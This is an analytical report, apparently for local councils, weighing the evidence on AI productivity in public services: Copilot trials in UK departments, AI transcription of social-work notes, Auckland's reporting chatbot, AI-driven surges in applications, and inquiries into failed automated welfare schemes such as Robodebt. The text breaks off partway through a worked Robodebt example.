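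Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, designed to remain useful as chatbots improved, suggests that a better model alone would bring modest gains. Caseworkers scored 73% with suggestions that were 80–93% correct and 76% with suggestions that were nearly always correct. Managers could get closer to the chatbot's accuracy by telling staff to follow it, but that would effectively automate the advice. Letting caseworkers use their discretion is also a weak safeguard if they can't tell good suggestions from bad. Gosciak and colleagues propose showing the exact wording of the rule beside each suggestion so that caseworkers can check it, and are testing whether this improves accuracy. But checking takes time, which caseworkers with a queue of clients may not have.

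## Office-assistant pilots and staff surveys

Half of the Colorado adjudicators believed that their drafting tool saved time, although the trial measured an average saving of four seconds. Most of the evidence on general office assistants consists of similar staff beliefs about time saved. Much of it comes from British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Copilot can summarise meetings, draft emails and search an organisation's files.

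### Three evaluations of one tool

Twelve public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in the last three months of 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Two of the twelve also reported on their own pilots, in the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The three reports cover some of the same people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate trials.

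| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who got them | Staff across 12 organisations | About 70% volunteers, 30% drawn at random | Volunteers and people whom colleagues nominated |
| Main evidence | One survey with 7,115 replies | 300 one-week diaries | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
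| Comparison with non-users | None | A few interviews and timed tasks | Yes, with a similar mix of grades and business areas |
| Finding on time | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks | 19 minutes a day |

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Each user chose a band for the time Copilot saved them on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. The survey gave users no way to report that Copilot had slowed them down.

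Ministers publicised the result in a UK government press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, which converted a saving of 26 minutes a day per user into 1,130 working years for the whole group. That total assumes all 20,000 users saved as much, on average, as the 7,115 who replied to the survey. If the others saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes a day. The true average is probably between the two. Non-respondents probably saved some time, since around 80% of licence holders used Copilot in any given month, but less than respondents did, since people who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it.

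### Diaries and timed tasks

The Department for Business and Trade asked its Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, and about a third did. For each use of Copilot, they recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time as lost if someone didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and eliminated the saving on presentations. For generating an image, a saving of an hour and a half became a loss of half an hour. The largest remaining saving was 1.3 hours for drafting a document, while using Copilot for an email saved about 12 minutes.

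Multiplying each task's average saving by the number of times people recorded it gives a total of about two hours a week per diary, or roughly 25 minutes a day, though the department calls these savings small. The total is close to the cross-government figure, and half of it comes from drafting documents and summarising meetings. According to Microsoft's records, licence holders used Copilot only a little more than once per working day, so each use would have to save more than 20 minutes. A saving that large is believable for a long report, but the estimate rests on people's guesses about work they never did by hand.

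To check the diaries, the evaluators timed 11 people on set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst then scored the work without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12m 37s | 41m 34s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7m 30s | 7m 43s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10m 47s | 18m 30s | 1.5 | 5 |
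| Analysing data in Excel | 25m 1s | 20m 33s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only two or three people did each task under each condition, so differences in skill could explain any of these results. Still, Copilot users finished the slide task nearly eight minutes sooner but with much less accurate work, and a survey that measured only time saved would count that as a success.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and the few colleagues of licence holders it consulted had noticed no improvement. But it had collected little data on productivity, so an increase may have gone undetected.

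### What the 19 minutes measures

The Department for Work and Pensions had the strongest design of the three, because it asked both users and non-users to estimate how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks. After adjustment for differences between the groups, users reported spending about 26 minutes less a day than non-users on searching for information, 25 minutes less on emails and 9 minutes less on meeting notes.

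The 19 minutes is the average of eight such estimates, which add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day. That total is hard to reconcile with the users' own answers, since only 30% said Copilot saved more than an hour a day. The department presents 19 minutes as the daily saving, but its method does not really measure a daily total.

The estimate also depends heavily on one adjustment. The unadjusted gap between the groups was 10 minutes, and allowing for grade, age, job and similar differences raised it to 11 or 12. It rose to 19 when the analysts also allowed for how interested staff had been in AI. The department suggests that keen people may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example by polishing their emails, so comparing them with less keen colleagues understates Copilot's effect. This may be right, but staff described their earlier interest only after months of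 using Copilot, and the department accepts that the experience could have influenced their answers. The published margin of error, 17 to 22 minutes, covers only chance, so a range of 10 to 19 would be fairer.

The same users' own estimates of time saved come to about 37 minutes a day under the Government Digital Service's midpoint method, well above even the 19-minute figure.

A trial at the tax department, HMRC, points towards the lower end of the range. Office Watch, a website about Microsoft software, reports in *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* that HMRC randomly assigned staff to groups and found a saving of about an hour a week, or 12 minutes a day. The article doesn't give the size of the trial or explain how HMRC measured time, so this is only a rough check.

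In October 2025, after a trial with more than 30,000 NHS staff, the health department announced that Copilot produced a time saving of 43 minutes a day. Office Watch, citing a freedom of information request reported in the magazine Private Eye, traces the figure to 86 case studies that the participating organisations had nominated. Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot installations, wrote the evaluation, which also contains an estimate of four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day.

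### From minutes to a budget

A full-time official on a 37-hour week works 444 minutes a day, so a 19-minute saving is 4.3% of the day and a 12-minute saving is 2.7%. The council must then subtract the cost of the licence and any checking time that staff left out of their estimates. Office Watch puts the NHS Copilot deal at around £120 million for 505,000 staff, or about £240 each, but doesn't give the length of the contract. The table assumes a licence at £250 a year, five minutes of extra checking a day, 225 working days and staff time at £20 an hour.

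| Per official, per year | If Copilot saves 19 minutes a day | If it saves 12 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | £1,425 | £900 |
| Extra checking | −£375 | −£375 |
| Licence | −£250 | −£250 |
| Remaining value | £800 | £275 |
| Share of the cost of a full-time official | 2.4% | 0.8% |

Checking time varies by task. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, checking an email usually took less time with Copilot than without, but checking took longer for 30% of slide decks. Some interviewees at the Department for Work and Pensions said that checking used up all the time saved.

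If saved time is counted as money, a licence covers its cost once it saves just over three minutes a day, so almost any survey will make an assistant look worthwhile. But the council pays for the licence in cash and gets back scattered minutes of staff time. Suppose it buys licences for 1,000 office staff, and each saves 14 minutes a day after checking the assistant's work. Together they free the equivalent of 32 full-time posts, while the licences cost as much as seven and a half. The council saves money only if it leaves at least eight posts empty and the remaining staff still get everything done.

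Saved time can become a cashable saving in a large team with a shared queue, such as benefits processing. If the minutes saved by 32 officials add up to one official's work, a manager can decide not to replace the next person who leaves. In a team of six planners with different jobs, the minutes never add up to a post. A saving is also cashable if the freed time lets the council serve more people, but only if people are waiting and someone counts the extra cases.

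The Copilot pilots show little of either. Among users at the Department for Work and Pensions who saved time, 89% spent some of it on other work, and about 60% on improving quality or on planning. Interviewees mentioned project delivery, strategy and support for senior leaders, which may be valuable but don't reduce any budget. All of them worked in central offices, because the trial left out jobcentres. In a council, costs rising at 1.5% a year would offset even the full 2.4% within two years.

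Evidence from Korea suggests that saved time often does not turn into output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a survey of 5,512 workers across the economy, conducted for the Bank of Korea. People who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about 17 minutes of a 444-minute day. The correlation between time saved and self-reported change in output was 0.008, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as slack during the day. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two rough guesses by the same person would correlate poorly even if saved time did raise output. Still, employers have no reason to assume that saved time raises output.

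### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticisms

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, published a briefing on claims that AI makes the public sector more productive. Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, sets out its criticisms in *Measuring up*. Studies measure saved time without showing that services improved, and they rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology. Many rely on people's estimates of their own time, sometimes without letting them report that a task took longer. Positive figures get the headlines, AI companies influence the research, and hardly anyone checks after a pilot whether the gains lasted.

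The Copilot evidence has most of the faults on this list. The cross-government survey gave respondents no way to report lost time, and none of the three evaluations compared its savings with the price of the licences. But the Department for Business and Trade published the tasks that took longer with Copilot, and the Department for Work and Pensions built a comparison group and described the weaknesses of its evaluation at length. Much of the damage came later, when a press release left out the qualifications.

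Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, quotes the briefing's warning that a single estimate can help decide billions in spending and "lock in technology choices for years to come". The press release about the 26 minutes also repeated the government's aim of saving £45 billion, of which it expects £36 billion to come from simplifying and automating services. A survey of how much time office staff think they save is almost no evidence for such a figure.

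The institute recommends reporting ranges, checking people's estimates against observed work, and tracking error rates and service quality alongside time. For a council, the error rate matters most. If each wrong decision costs £400, as in the earlier example, an assistant that caused two extra errors per official each year would cancel the £800 in the table.

### Why staff time and satisfaction still count

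An AI assistant can be worth paying for even if it doesn't save the budget any money. Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale than comparable non-users. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. One user with a hearing disability could finally relax enough in meetings to take a sip of water, because they would have a record of the conversation afterwards. Suh and Oh also found that workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied even when they produced no more, a gain that productivity statistics leave out.

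Less tedious work might also help a council keep staff without raising pay as much, which would ease the cost disease a little. This is plausible, but none of the three evaluations measured resignations or sick leave. The satisfaction figures may be too high as well, since 77% of the Department for Work and Pensions' users were extremely interested in keeping their licences and so had a reason to answer favourably.

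A council could instead decide in advance how staff should use the saved time. Fourteen minutes a day is about 52 hours a year, enough to reopen a fair number of disputed files. At £20 an hour, this time would cover its cost if it prevented three wrong decisions. Without a plan, the time may go to whoever asks for it first. Parker reports that some managers in the institute's research on transcription tools for social workers implied they might use the saved time to increase caseloads. That would raise output at first, but it could also lead to more stress and resignations and less careful work.

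### Use without permission

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that few British employers have raised their demands on staff so far. Its survey, from March 2025, covers 3,362 public employees in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. About 80% of those who used generative AI felt more productive, but only 29% said it had raised their employer's expectations. Much of the 29% comes from South Africa, where more than half of users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. Either most employers are leaving the gains with their staff, or the gains are too small for managers to notice.

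| | Staff who have used generative AI at work | Staff who say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 55% | 36% |
| EU countries | 65% | 19% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 84% | About 50% |

These figures probably overstate use, because Esnaashari and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. The gap between the two columns is still large, and in Britain use had risen from 22% in their 2023 survey. Most people used the tools for emails and documents, and few used them to deal directly with the public, though in a council those emails and documents may include letters refusing someone help.

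A manager who doesn't know that an official drafts refusal letters in ChatGPT has no reason to check whether the letters give the real grounds for the decision. If a claimant objects, the council has no record of what the official typed in or what ChatGPT produced, and the claimant's details may be stored in a private account. Fourteen months after the government published its generative AI framework, only 8% of the UK respondents had heard of it, although nearly half worked in local government and may not have thought it was meant for them.

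Esnaashari and colleagues suggest passing guidance through supervisors, who use generative AI more than their staff do (77% against 62%) and know more about the rules. Supervisors are also more enthusiastic, so they need firmer evidence than their own impressions. A council could supply an approved tool that logs each request, and have supervisors regularly check a sample of AI-drafted letters against the case files.

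At the Department for Business and Trade, some staff with Copilot licences had not read the security guidance or thought it irrelevant to their role, and others confused the licensed version with the free chat version. Some skipped checks on work they did not plan to share, and 22% of the staff who kept diaries had caught Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact.

### Copilot then and assistants now

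All three evaluations cover Copilot in late 2024 and early 2025, and assistants have improved greatly since. The poor results in Excel and PowerPoint are the least likely to hold today. Microsoft introduced Copilot agents during the cross-government trial, too late for the Government Digital Service to study them. An agent that assembles a whole case file could free hours at a time. A council can turn those hours into fewer posts or more cases far more easily than it can scattered minutes. The official would still have to check the file, which takes longer for someone who did not assemble it.

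The alternative to a paid licence has also changed. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, and many officials elsewhere already use ChatGPT. A council deciding whether to buy licences needs to know what the paid tool adds to the free ones, because comparing it with no AI at all would overstate the benefit.

The cleanest way to test an AI office assistant is to allocate licences by lot among the staff who want one, then compare cases closed and decisions overturned between those who got a licence and those who didn't. The Department for Business and Trade gave out about 300 licences by lot, but it never compared those users with the staff who missed out.

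## AI in daily use in councils

The Copilot pilots mostly collected office staff's opinions of a general assistant after a few months. Councils have meanwhile built more specialised tools into everyday services, which social workers use to write up visits and residents use to report graffiti. Some residents also use their own AI tools to write claims and objections, which adds to councils' work. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and councils' own figures, which are useful for learning how a tool goes wrong but a poor guide to how much money it saves.

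### From a conversation to an official record

*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) estimates that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, largely because they have so much to write up. Transcription tools record a conversation and draft the case note. By early 2025, 85 British councils were using one of these tools, Magic Notes, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*.

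Newcastle City Council has published a description of how its adult social care staff use Magic Notes. The social worker asks for consent and records the conversation on a council device. The audio goes to Beam, the tool's maker, where one AI model transcribes it and an OpenAI language model writes a summary. The social worker reads the draft, corrects it and pastes it into the council's case management system, where it becomes the official case note that staff use to assess people's needs and plan their care. Beam deletes its copies, including the audio, within 120 days.

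Both automated steps can introduce errors. Beam reports 98% accuracy for the transcription. If that means 98% of words, an hour's conversation of about 9,000 words would contain about 180 errors. Most would be harmless, but Newcastle lists people with strong accents or atypical speech as particularly at risk of being misrepresented. The 98% figure also doesn't cover the summary, where the language model selects what to keep and how to phrase it.

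### What councils say they save

Several councils have published figures showing large time savings from Magic Notes. Community Care reports the figures for Swindon and Ealing. The others come from Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* and from a talk by Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway. His talk is in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar transcript from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

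| Council | Basis for the figure | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Swindon | Council data from a four-month trial in 2024 | Assessment conversations cut from 90 minutes to 35, follow-up notes from 4 hours to 1.5 |
| Ealing | Council's own calculation | 44–50% less time on admin |
| Somerset | Estimates by staff in a pilot with 20 people | About 11 hours a week per practitioner |
| Dumfries and Galloway | Staff reports and council data from one team | Up to 9 hours a week |

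Somerset's 11 hours is about seven times the weekly saving the Department for Work and Pensions estimated for Copilot. Social workers write much more than most officials, so a bigger saving is plausible. But these are the councils' own figures, and some managers have told researchers that they were under pressure to show a return on investment.

Swindon's shorter conversations are the hardest to explain. Morgan says some staff estimate that they lose 30–40% of a complex meeting to taking notes. Even if Swindon's staff had lost 40% and the tool recovered all of it, a 90-minute conversation would still last 54 minutes. The remaining 19 minutes of the reduction must have another cause, perhaps easier cases or less talking. If social workers talked less, they cut the part of the assessment that matters most to the person being assessed.

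Dumfries and Galloway found that its children's social workers worked about nine hours a week more than it paid them for. The council considered hiring administrative staff but had no budget, so it tried Magic Notes, starting with a team that protects adults at risk. If the tool saves those nine hours, social workers do less unpaid overtime but the pay bill stays the same. Morgan says that cutting costs was never the aim. The council plans to repeat its study of how staff spend their time after a year of full use of the tool, which should give firmer evidence than the estimates in the table.

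Beam also commissioned an evaluation from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The evaluation covered 91 staff in three councils, who gave the tool an average score of 4.26 out of 5. Many of the 11 people interviewed praised it but also complained of misspelt names and invented detail. One said it was "almost making professional judgements" about things nobody had said.

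### What social workers told independent researchers

The best independent evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, at 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025. The interviewees had experience with the tools, so people who had tried one and given up may be missing. Nearly all reported benefits, but these varied widely. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. According to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one social worker could see four times as many people a month. Others had cleared backlogs or stopped working at weekends.

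The interviewees also described serious errors. One tool's draft attributed signs of suicidal ideation to a client, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the error. Another interviewee had seen wrong names and a passage about someone's cat in a child's file because a colleague hadn't proofread the note. Recordings made in hospitals, or in large families where people talked over each other, tended to produce poor drafts. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

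All the councils relied on the social worker to catch such errors, but nobody had defined what checking meant. Some interviewees compared the draft line by line with their memory of the visit, which took so long that they saved no time. Others skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it in. None of them thought errors were getting into their own records, though several had seen errors in colleagues' records. People rarely know which errors they have missed, so their confidence is weak evidence that the checks work.

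Suppose a thorough check of a note takes an hour and a skim takes two minutes. At £20 an hour, skimming saves about £19 per note. If a serious error costs £400 to put right, as in the earlier examples, skimming stops being worthwhile once it lets through one extra serious error in every 21 notes. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower, because most councils measure hours saved but not errors. A time saving published without an error rate may come largely from skipped checks.

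Some errors would get past even a careful reader. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which is harder to spot than an invented fact because each sentence looks reasonable. The law firm Browne Jacobson, commenting on the study in *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), is more worried that some staff use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans. The tool then helps to make the decision as well as record the evidence for it.

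Responsibility for all this falls on the individual social worker. Some councils ban transcription tools from statutory assessments, while others encourage them. Some police forces forbid AI recording in joint meetings, and others allow it. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on care law, concludes from the study that front-line staff often make the legal and ethical judgements themselves. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, asked in the CELCIS webinar whether the social worker, the council or the company that trained the model should answer for a wrong decision that began with an AI error. He considers the question unsettled.

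Councils also differ over who gets the time saved. Most interviewees decided for themselves how to use it, and some spent it with families. But one manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. The same staff would see more people, though the council's budget wouldn't fall. Staff would also have less time for checks, which are the only safeguard.

The public seems to care a great deal about whether staff check AI-written notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,127 carers read about a fictional care assessment. They were randomly assigned to a version in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. The carers rated the version with no mention of a check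 much worse on almost everything, including fairness. They rated the checked version above handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information, but below them for privacy and for treating the person as a person. The carers were not judging their own assessments, but the findings suggest that people who agree to be recorded assume someone will read the summary properly.

### Why a wrong note is hard to contest

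In a hypothetical case, a man tells a social worker that he can wash himself when his daughter is there to steady him. The AI summary records him as someone who "manages washing independently". The social worker, who has three more visits that day, skims it and pastes it in. Two months later the council decides that he needs less help than he asked for.

The man first has to find out what the note says. The letter about his care may give the conclusion without the sentence it depends on, and he may not know that he can ask for his file. When he does see the sentence, he can't tell from it whether it came from him, the social worker or the language model. The social worker approved the note and may now remember the visit the way the note describes it. The recording could settle the matter, but Newcastle's supplier deletes recordings after at most 120 days and Dumfries and Galloway's after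 at most 90, so it will be gone if the man first sees the note at a yearly review.

Handwritten notes were no easier to contest, because there was no recording to check them against. Morgan admits that his own notes became shorter and less informative as he got busier, and he thinks the new ones give a fuller account of people's lives. AI transcription therefore gives councils better evidence than they had before, but only until the recording is deleted. Keeping a permanent archive of people discussing their health and money would be a serious privacy risk. A council could reduce the conflict between privacy and accountability by sending each person the summary within a week or two, while the audio still exists, and by keeping the recording until the time limit for challenging the decision has passed.

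Newcastle council explains only what happens if someone objects to the recording in the appeals and review section of its description. Staff then go back to pen and paper, and the person's care isn't affected. That protects people who distrust the tool from the start, but not someone who agreed to it and later finds a mistake. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-written care records to be labelled as such, so that a court or a reviewer knows to ask how the note came about.

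An error in the notes matters more if software also reads them. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested the use of a language model to read past case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency, which feared that it was staying involved with some families for too long. The model could help to pick out notes that recorded progress towards a family's goals, and so show where work had stalled. It failed on cases that depended on professional judgement, where staff most wanted help. If the notes had been AI summaries, any detail left out of them would also have been unavailable to the model.

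### Chatbots for residents

Auckland Council's *New AI assistant for fast, easy problem reporting* (2026) announced a chatbot that takes reports of graffiti, illegal dumping, roaming dogs, missed bin collections and noisy parties. A resident describes the problem or sends a photo, and a language model picks out the details, asks follow-up questions and files the report. About 1,000 Aucklanders tested it before its April launch.

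Residents had used Auckland Council's AI tool to report more than 4,000 problems by 20 June, according to the council's *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request* (2026). The council says that reporting a problem with the tool takes eight to nine minutes less than calling its contact centre. In early testing, 80% of users found the tool easy to use, compared with 42% for the existing channels.

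The eight or nine minutes saved are the resident's time, not staff time. Across 4,000 reports, the saving is at most about 600 hours, and less if some people would otherwise have used the website or not reported anything. This reduces residents' administrative burden, which council accounts don't usually record. The council says the tool also helps staff use their time better, but it gave no figures for calls avoided or staff hours saved. Users had opened more than 10,000 sessions, at least two for every report. Some of those who didn't file a report probably wanted information, and others may have given up.

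After a resident reports a loose dog, someone still has to catch it. When the chatbot launched, the council was working to speed up its internal processes for fixing problems. If easier reporting brings in more reports and the number of crews stays the same, residents will wait longer for problems to be fixed, even though reporting them takes less time.

Auckland Council also tells users that the chatbot doesn't save conversations automatically, and that anyone who wants a record should take a screenshot. The lack of an automatic record would matter much more for a question about benefits or housing than for a missed bin, because a resident who acted on wrong advice would have to prove what the chatbot had told them.

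The risk is greater when a city's chatbot answers legal questions. New York's MyCity chatbot gave employers wrong advice about tips. An employer who followed it would have broken the law, and workers would have lost money without having been part of the conversation or having a decision to appeal against. Auckland avoided most of this risk by limiting its tool to a few kinds of report and to information from the council's own web pages, but this also limits how much the tool can save.

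### When applying becomes cheap

Residents' own AI tools may affect councils' costs as much as anything councils buy. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected cases in which AI seems to have helped the public send a service more requests, or longer and more complicated ones, than it could comfortably handle. They call this "agentic flooding", although in 87% of their cases people used a language model only to write text and did the rest themselves.

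A search for public services where AI had changed demand covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to tax. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. To count, a case needed a specific way in which AI could make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. A person reviewed the cases, and 84 passed. Officials themselves attributed the change to AI in 58 of them. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

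Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, saw their caseload rise by 55% in 2025 and largely blamed AI. In some cases, letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Dutch municipalities face a surge of objections to the property valuations they use for tax. British examples include responses to councils' local plans, which set out where homes and businesses may go.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the collection cannot show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those, volume began to rise before ChatGPT existed. They argue that the whole pattern could be an illusion only if officials in many different services were all wrong. But the officials have read the same news about AI, and the study found services that blame AI because it searched for them. Staff in an overstretched office may also prefer to blame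 AI rather than their own staffing. On the other hand, officials can recognise ChatGPT's prose in a long letter but not in a short online form, so the study probably misses many cases.

In the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), Chief Ombudsman John Allen says New Zealand agencies have also seen a significant increase in people using AI to request official information. His investigators also receive more complaints that appear to be AI-written. Allen says AI helps people who struggle to explain their problem, but some of the complaints bury the problem in small details or add false information, and these take longer to investigate.

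There is better evidence that easier access raises demand in general. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. The app did not use language models, but it made contacting the city easier, as language models do.

A rise of that size can cancel much of the saving from automation. Suppose a council decides 10,000 claims a year at £50 each, and software cuts the cost to £37.50. The annual bill falls from £500,000 to £375,000, but returns to £500,000 if claims rise by a third. In general, a saving of a fraction *s* on each claim disappears when the number of claims grows by *s* / (1 − *s*). A 10% saving is lost when claims grow by about 11%, and a 50% saving when they double. These limits are lower if each claim also comes with a ten-page letter that someone has to read.

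Processing the extra claims costs less than paying them. If half of them are valid and each is worth £100 a month, payments rise by about £165,000 a month, which is more than the software saved in a year. Indiana's new system saved money by losing claimants, whereas here people get help that they were always entitled to. This still strains budgets, because governments often assume that many people won't claim. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which bases its budgets on past take-up.

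Appeals work the same way. In the earlier example of automated benefit decisions, the agency's books showed only £32 of the full £67 cost per decision, because few of the people it had wronged appealed. If AI helped all of them to appeal, the agency would bear the whole cost. Easier appeals would also attract people who hadn't been wronged. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the German claimants became more likely to win. But if the success rate held steady while the caseload rose by 55%, the courts would correct 55% more wrong decisions.

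### How governments respond

In 56% of the cases, governments had responded explicitly to the surge, often with mild measures such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible responses into those that reduce demand and those that increase the capacity to meet it, which have very different effects on access.

| Response | Share of the 84 cases | How quickly it works | Effect on access |
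|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, limits on the number of requests, in-person appointments, closed online channels | 17% | Fast | Deters poorer and less confident people most |
| Lower payments, narrower eligibility, fines for failed applications | Not counted | Needs legislation | Takes away part of what people were applying for |
| Redesign, with structured forms, digital identity or payment without an application | 15%, all small changes | Can take years | Can make applying easier for everyone with a digital identity |
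| AI tools for sorting, summarising or checking requests | 25%, nearly all for one step | Moderate | Keeps the channel open, but staff may read less of what people send |

Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japan used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. Such measures are attractive because an overwhelmed office can introduce them at once. But a fee favours people who can easily pay, regardless of the merit of their case. Refunding those who win would help, though they would still need the money up front. A fee also doesn't shorten letters, and length was the more common problem.

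The Dutch response was a more precise reform that stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request. It removes the commercial reason for objecting in bulk, but owners can still object to their valuation. Some who relied on such firms will probably no longer do so.

When councils use AI to read AI-written submissions, people can still take part formally, but officials may not read what they send. British authorities have used AI tools to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of responses to local plans. Sentiment analysis can show how many people oppose a housing site but miss the one response pointing out that the site floods. If no official reads that response, its author has not been heard and has no way of knowing. The same would apply to an appeal letter that a caseworker saw only in summary.

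Redesigning services is the only response that can both cut costs and improve access. If a council already holds records showing that someone qualifies for help, it can pay them without asking for an application, so there is nothing for an AI tool to write. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now, because redesign takes too long to begin once a surge has arrived. They think the most exposed services are those that are worth a lot to the applicant and have so far relied on difficult paperwork to keep numbers down. For councils, that description fits property tax objections and also seems to fit applications for social care.

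### What holds councils back

A 2025 survey by the Local Government Association found that 95% of UK councils were using or exploring generative AI. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) cite that figure and ask why responsible use lags behind. They interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. The sample is small and came partly through the researchers' own contacts, so the interviews show which obstacles exist but not how common they are.

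One obstacle is that staff use AI without waiting for permission. Interviewees said that council employees were putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, and one estimated that council use of it was growing by well over a thousand users a month. The council then has no record of what the software contributed, as with the refusal letters that officials draft in private accounts. A ban alone is unlikely to work while the approved tools are worse than the free ones.

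Councils also have little power over their suppliers. One interviewee described a small number of specialist suppliers who add their own AI to existing products and charge councils for it. Another said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors", because suppliers may act on complaints slowly or not at all. This dependence affects accountability as well as price. A council that finds its transcription tool makes errors with a particular accent can warn its staff, but only the supplier can fix the tool.

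Skills are scarce too. LGA's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a pilot in which 25 councils tested Minute, a transcription tool built by the government's own AI team, and identifies digital literacy as a significant challenge. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff to use Magic Notes, and about 300 now use it regularly. Morgan made the training compulsory but left use of the tool optional, because he wanted sceptical staff to gain confidence from watching colleagues. That is probably wise, but it means a council may pay to train three or four people for each regular user.

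The other two obstacles that Lyu and colleagues identify are a lack of standard definitions and measurements, and gaps in human accountability. These reinforce each other. Parker notes that councils can't compare how accurate or biased different transcription tools are, so managers choose one based on the supplier's figures and staff opinion. They then can't tell whether an error in a file comes from a careless social worker or a poor tool, and the social worker tends to get the blame.

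Central government is building an alternative. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes a transcription tool that the local government ministry wants to offer to about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. If the evaluation goes well, all English councils could use the tool for housing services. The ministry will track how long officers spend on case notes and whether backlogs shrink. If it also compared a sample of notes with the recordings before the recordings were deleted, councils would learn how many errors officers miss when they check the notes.

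## Inquiries into automated welfare decisions that failed

Councils that use AI to draft care notes rarely count the errors, so nobody knows how much harm the tools do. The evidence is much better for three older welfare systems, because commissioners, MPs, auditors and judges obtained documents that governments had not published. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits system and Michigan's unemployment fraud system each wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Indiana's call centres cut people off from benefits, but these three systems also claimed back payments people had already spent.

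Inquiries examine only the systems that went badly wrong, so they can't show how often automation fails. They are much better evidence of how failures unfold and what it costs to fix them.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Department of Human Services spread the tax office's figure evenly over a period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income. It then compared this assumed income with what the person had reported at the time, and the system flagged a possible overpayment if the assumed income was higher.

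In an invented example with simplified rules, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight. A person can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar cuts the benefit by 50 cents. A café employs a casual worker all year but gives him shifts only in the first 13 fortnights, when he earns A$1,600 a fortnight and claims no benefit. In the other 13 he has no shifts, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. He earns A$20,800 over the year, an average of A$800 a fortnight.

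| Each fortnight on benefit | Using his real income | Using the yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$800 |
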